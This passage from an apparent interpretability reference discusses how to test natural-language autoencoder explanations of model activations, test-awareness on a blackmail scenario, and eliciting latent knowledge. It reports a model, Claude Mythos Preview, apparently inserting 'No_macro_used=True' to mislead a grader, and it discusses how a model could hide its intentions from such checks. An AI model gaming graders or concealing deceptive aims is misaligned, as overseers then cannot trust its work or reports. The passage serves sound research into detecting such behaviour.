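Because one explanation out of 50 is enough to flag a response, even rare errors can inflate the measure. If false alarms were independent and occurred in 0.1 percent of explanations, they would flag about 5 percent of responses (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). At 1 percent, they would flag about 39 percent. The low rate on ordinary coding sessions suggests that false alarms are rare there, but they could be more common on text that looks like an exam. The measure can also miss awareness. On the blackmail test, it flagged fewer responses than the number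 that openly mentioned a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using it to compare conditions, not to estimate how strongly a model believes something.

The steering result is good evidence against an inverted code, in which the measure would have moved in the opposite direction. It also shows that the explanations respond to the activations. Šekrst and Geld object that none of the three changes tests whether the state is a belief. A state that represents artificial wording or a benchmark's format would respond the same way.

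Researchers could separate these possibilities by varying the format and the evidence of testing independently. They could give the model an exam question with convincing signs that a student needs help with it, and a casual message with convincing signs that it is part of a test. A state that tracks format should be stronger for the exam question, while a state that represents a belief about being tested should be stronger for the casual message.

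The other tests would each settle something different:

- Suppressing the state and watching what the model does would show whether the state affects its behaviour. If the model became more willing to blackmail Kyle, the state would matter for safety under either description.
- Asking a reader to predict behaviour would show whether the claim adds anything to the transcript. Karvonen and colleagues doubt that this case has a clean counterfactual, and removing every sign of a test would often change the task as well.
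- Telling the model in hidden instructions that it is being tested, while keeping the visible conversation the same, would give the NLA a known answer. The result would not show how well it detects a suspicion that the model formed from subtle cues.
- Finding the same distinction with a probe would confirm that the activation contains it, but the probe could also be responding to format.

Asking the model whether it thinks it is being tested has different weaknesses. The question may prompt the model to draw a conclusion it had not reached before, and the model may not answer honestly.

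### Which failures each test can detect

The table includes tests from earlier in this reference, such as paraphrasing and rival accounts. A wrong causal role means the state exists but does not do what the explanation claims.

| Test | Private code | Inverted code | Idle clause | False detail | Wrong causal role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | If it depends on wording | No | No | No | No |
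| Reconstructor trained only on truthful text | Yes | Yes | No | If it moves the reconstruction | No |
| Rival account | No | No | Yes | Weakly | No |
| Comparison with the source text | If it uses false claims about the text | For claims about the text | No | For claims about the text | No |
| Steering with an edited explanation | For the edited words | Yes | If the edit has no effect on the reconstruction | No | Partly |
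| Swapping in a vector from outside the pair | No | Yes | No | If the detail affects behaviour | Yes, unless a rival account predicts the same result |
| Prediction by an independent reader | Yes | Yes | No | If it changes the prediction | For causes that a prompt edit can change |
| Planted answer | Yes | Yes | No | For the planted fact | If the researchers know the planted role |
| Agreement with other methods | Sometimes | Yes | No | Rarely | Mainly with attribution graphs |

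A "yes" means that the test can expose the failure, though it may sometimes miss it. Every test relevant to causal roles needs a definite prediction about behaviour, and such predictions are hardest to get for intentions.

### Why intentions are hardest to check

Researchers call the general problem "eliciting latent knowledge", after a 2021 report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center. In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault that people can see only through a camera. If a thief tampers with the camera, the system may have information that the diamond is gone even though the picture still looks normal.

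Suppose people train a reporter, a model that answers questions based on the system's internal state. They can reward correct answers only when they know what happened. One reporter might learn to answer from the information in the system's internal state, and another to give the answer a person watching the camera would give. If the camera is reliable during training, both give the same answers there. Their answers differ only when the camera is wrong, which is when people need the reporter most.

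The warm start gives an NLA something like the second reporter, because it teaches the verbalizer to reproduce guesses that Claude made from the text alone. Training on reconstruction may then fail to correct a plausible but wrong guess about a motive.

Šekrst and Geld point out that developers recommend checking an NLA's hypotheses by other means, but that such means are most often lacking for hidden aims and strategic deception. Researchers can plant an aim in a model so that the right answer is known, but only for the model they altered. Karvonen and colleagues accept that tests with checkable answers are a proxy for detecting hidden aims and deception, but argue that it is still a bad sign if a tool fails them.

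According to the NLA, Claude Mythos Preview added "No_macro_used=True" to its script to mislead a grader. Researchers could test this by removing every hint of grading and running the task again. If the model still added the variable, the claim would look doubtful. If it didn't, the model may have intended to deceive the grader, or it may have learned in training that such lines score well and added one out of habit whenever a task looked graded. Researchers could try to distinguish these explanations by using a grader that the line could not fool, because a model trying to deceive should then try something else. But a model that wanted to hide its intention could leave the line as it was, which would look like habit.
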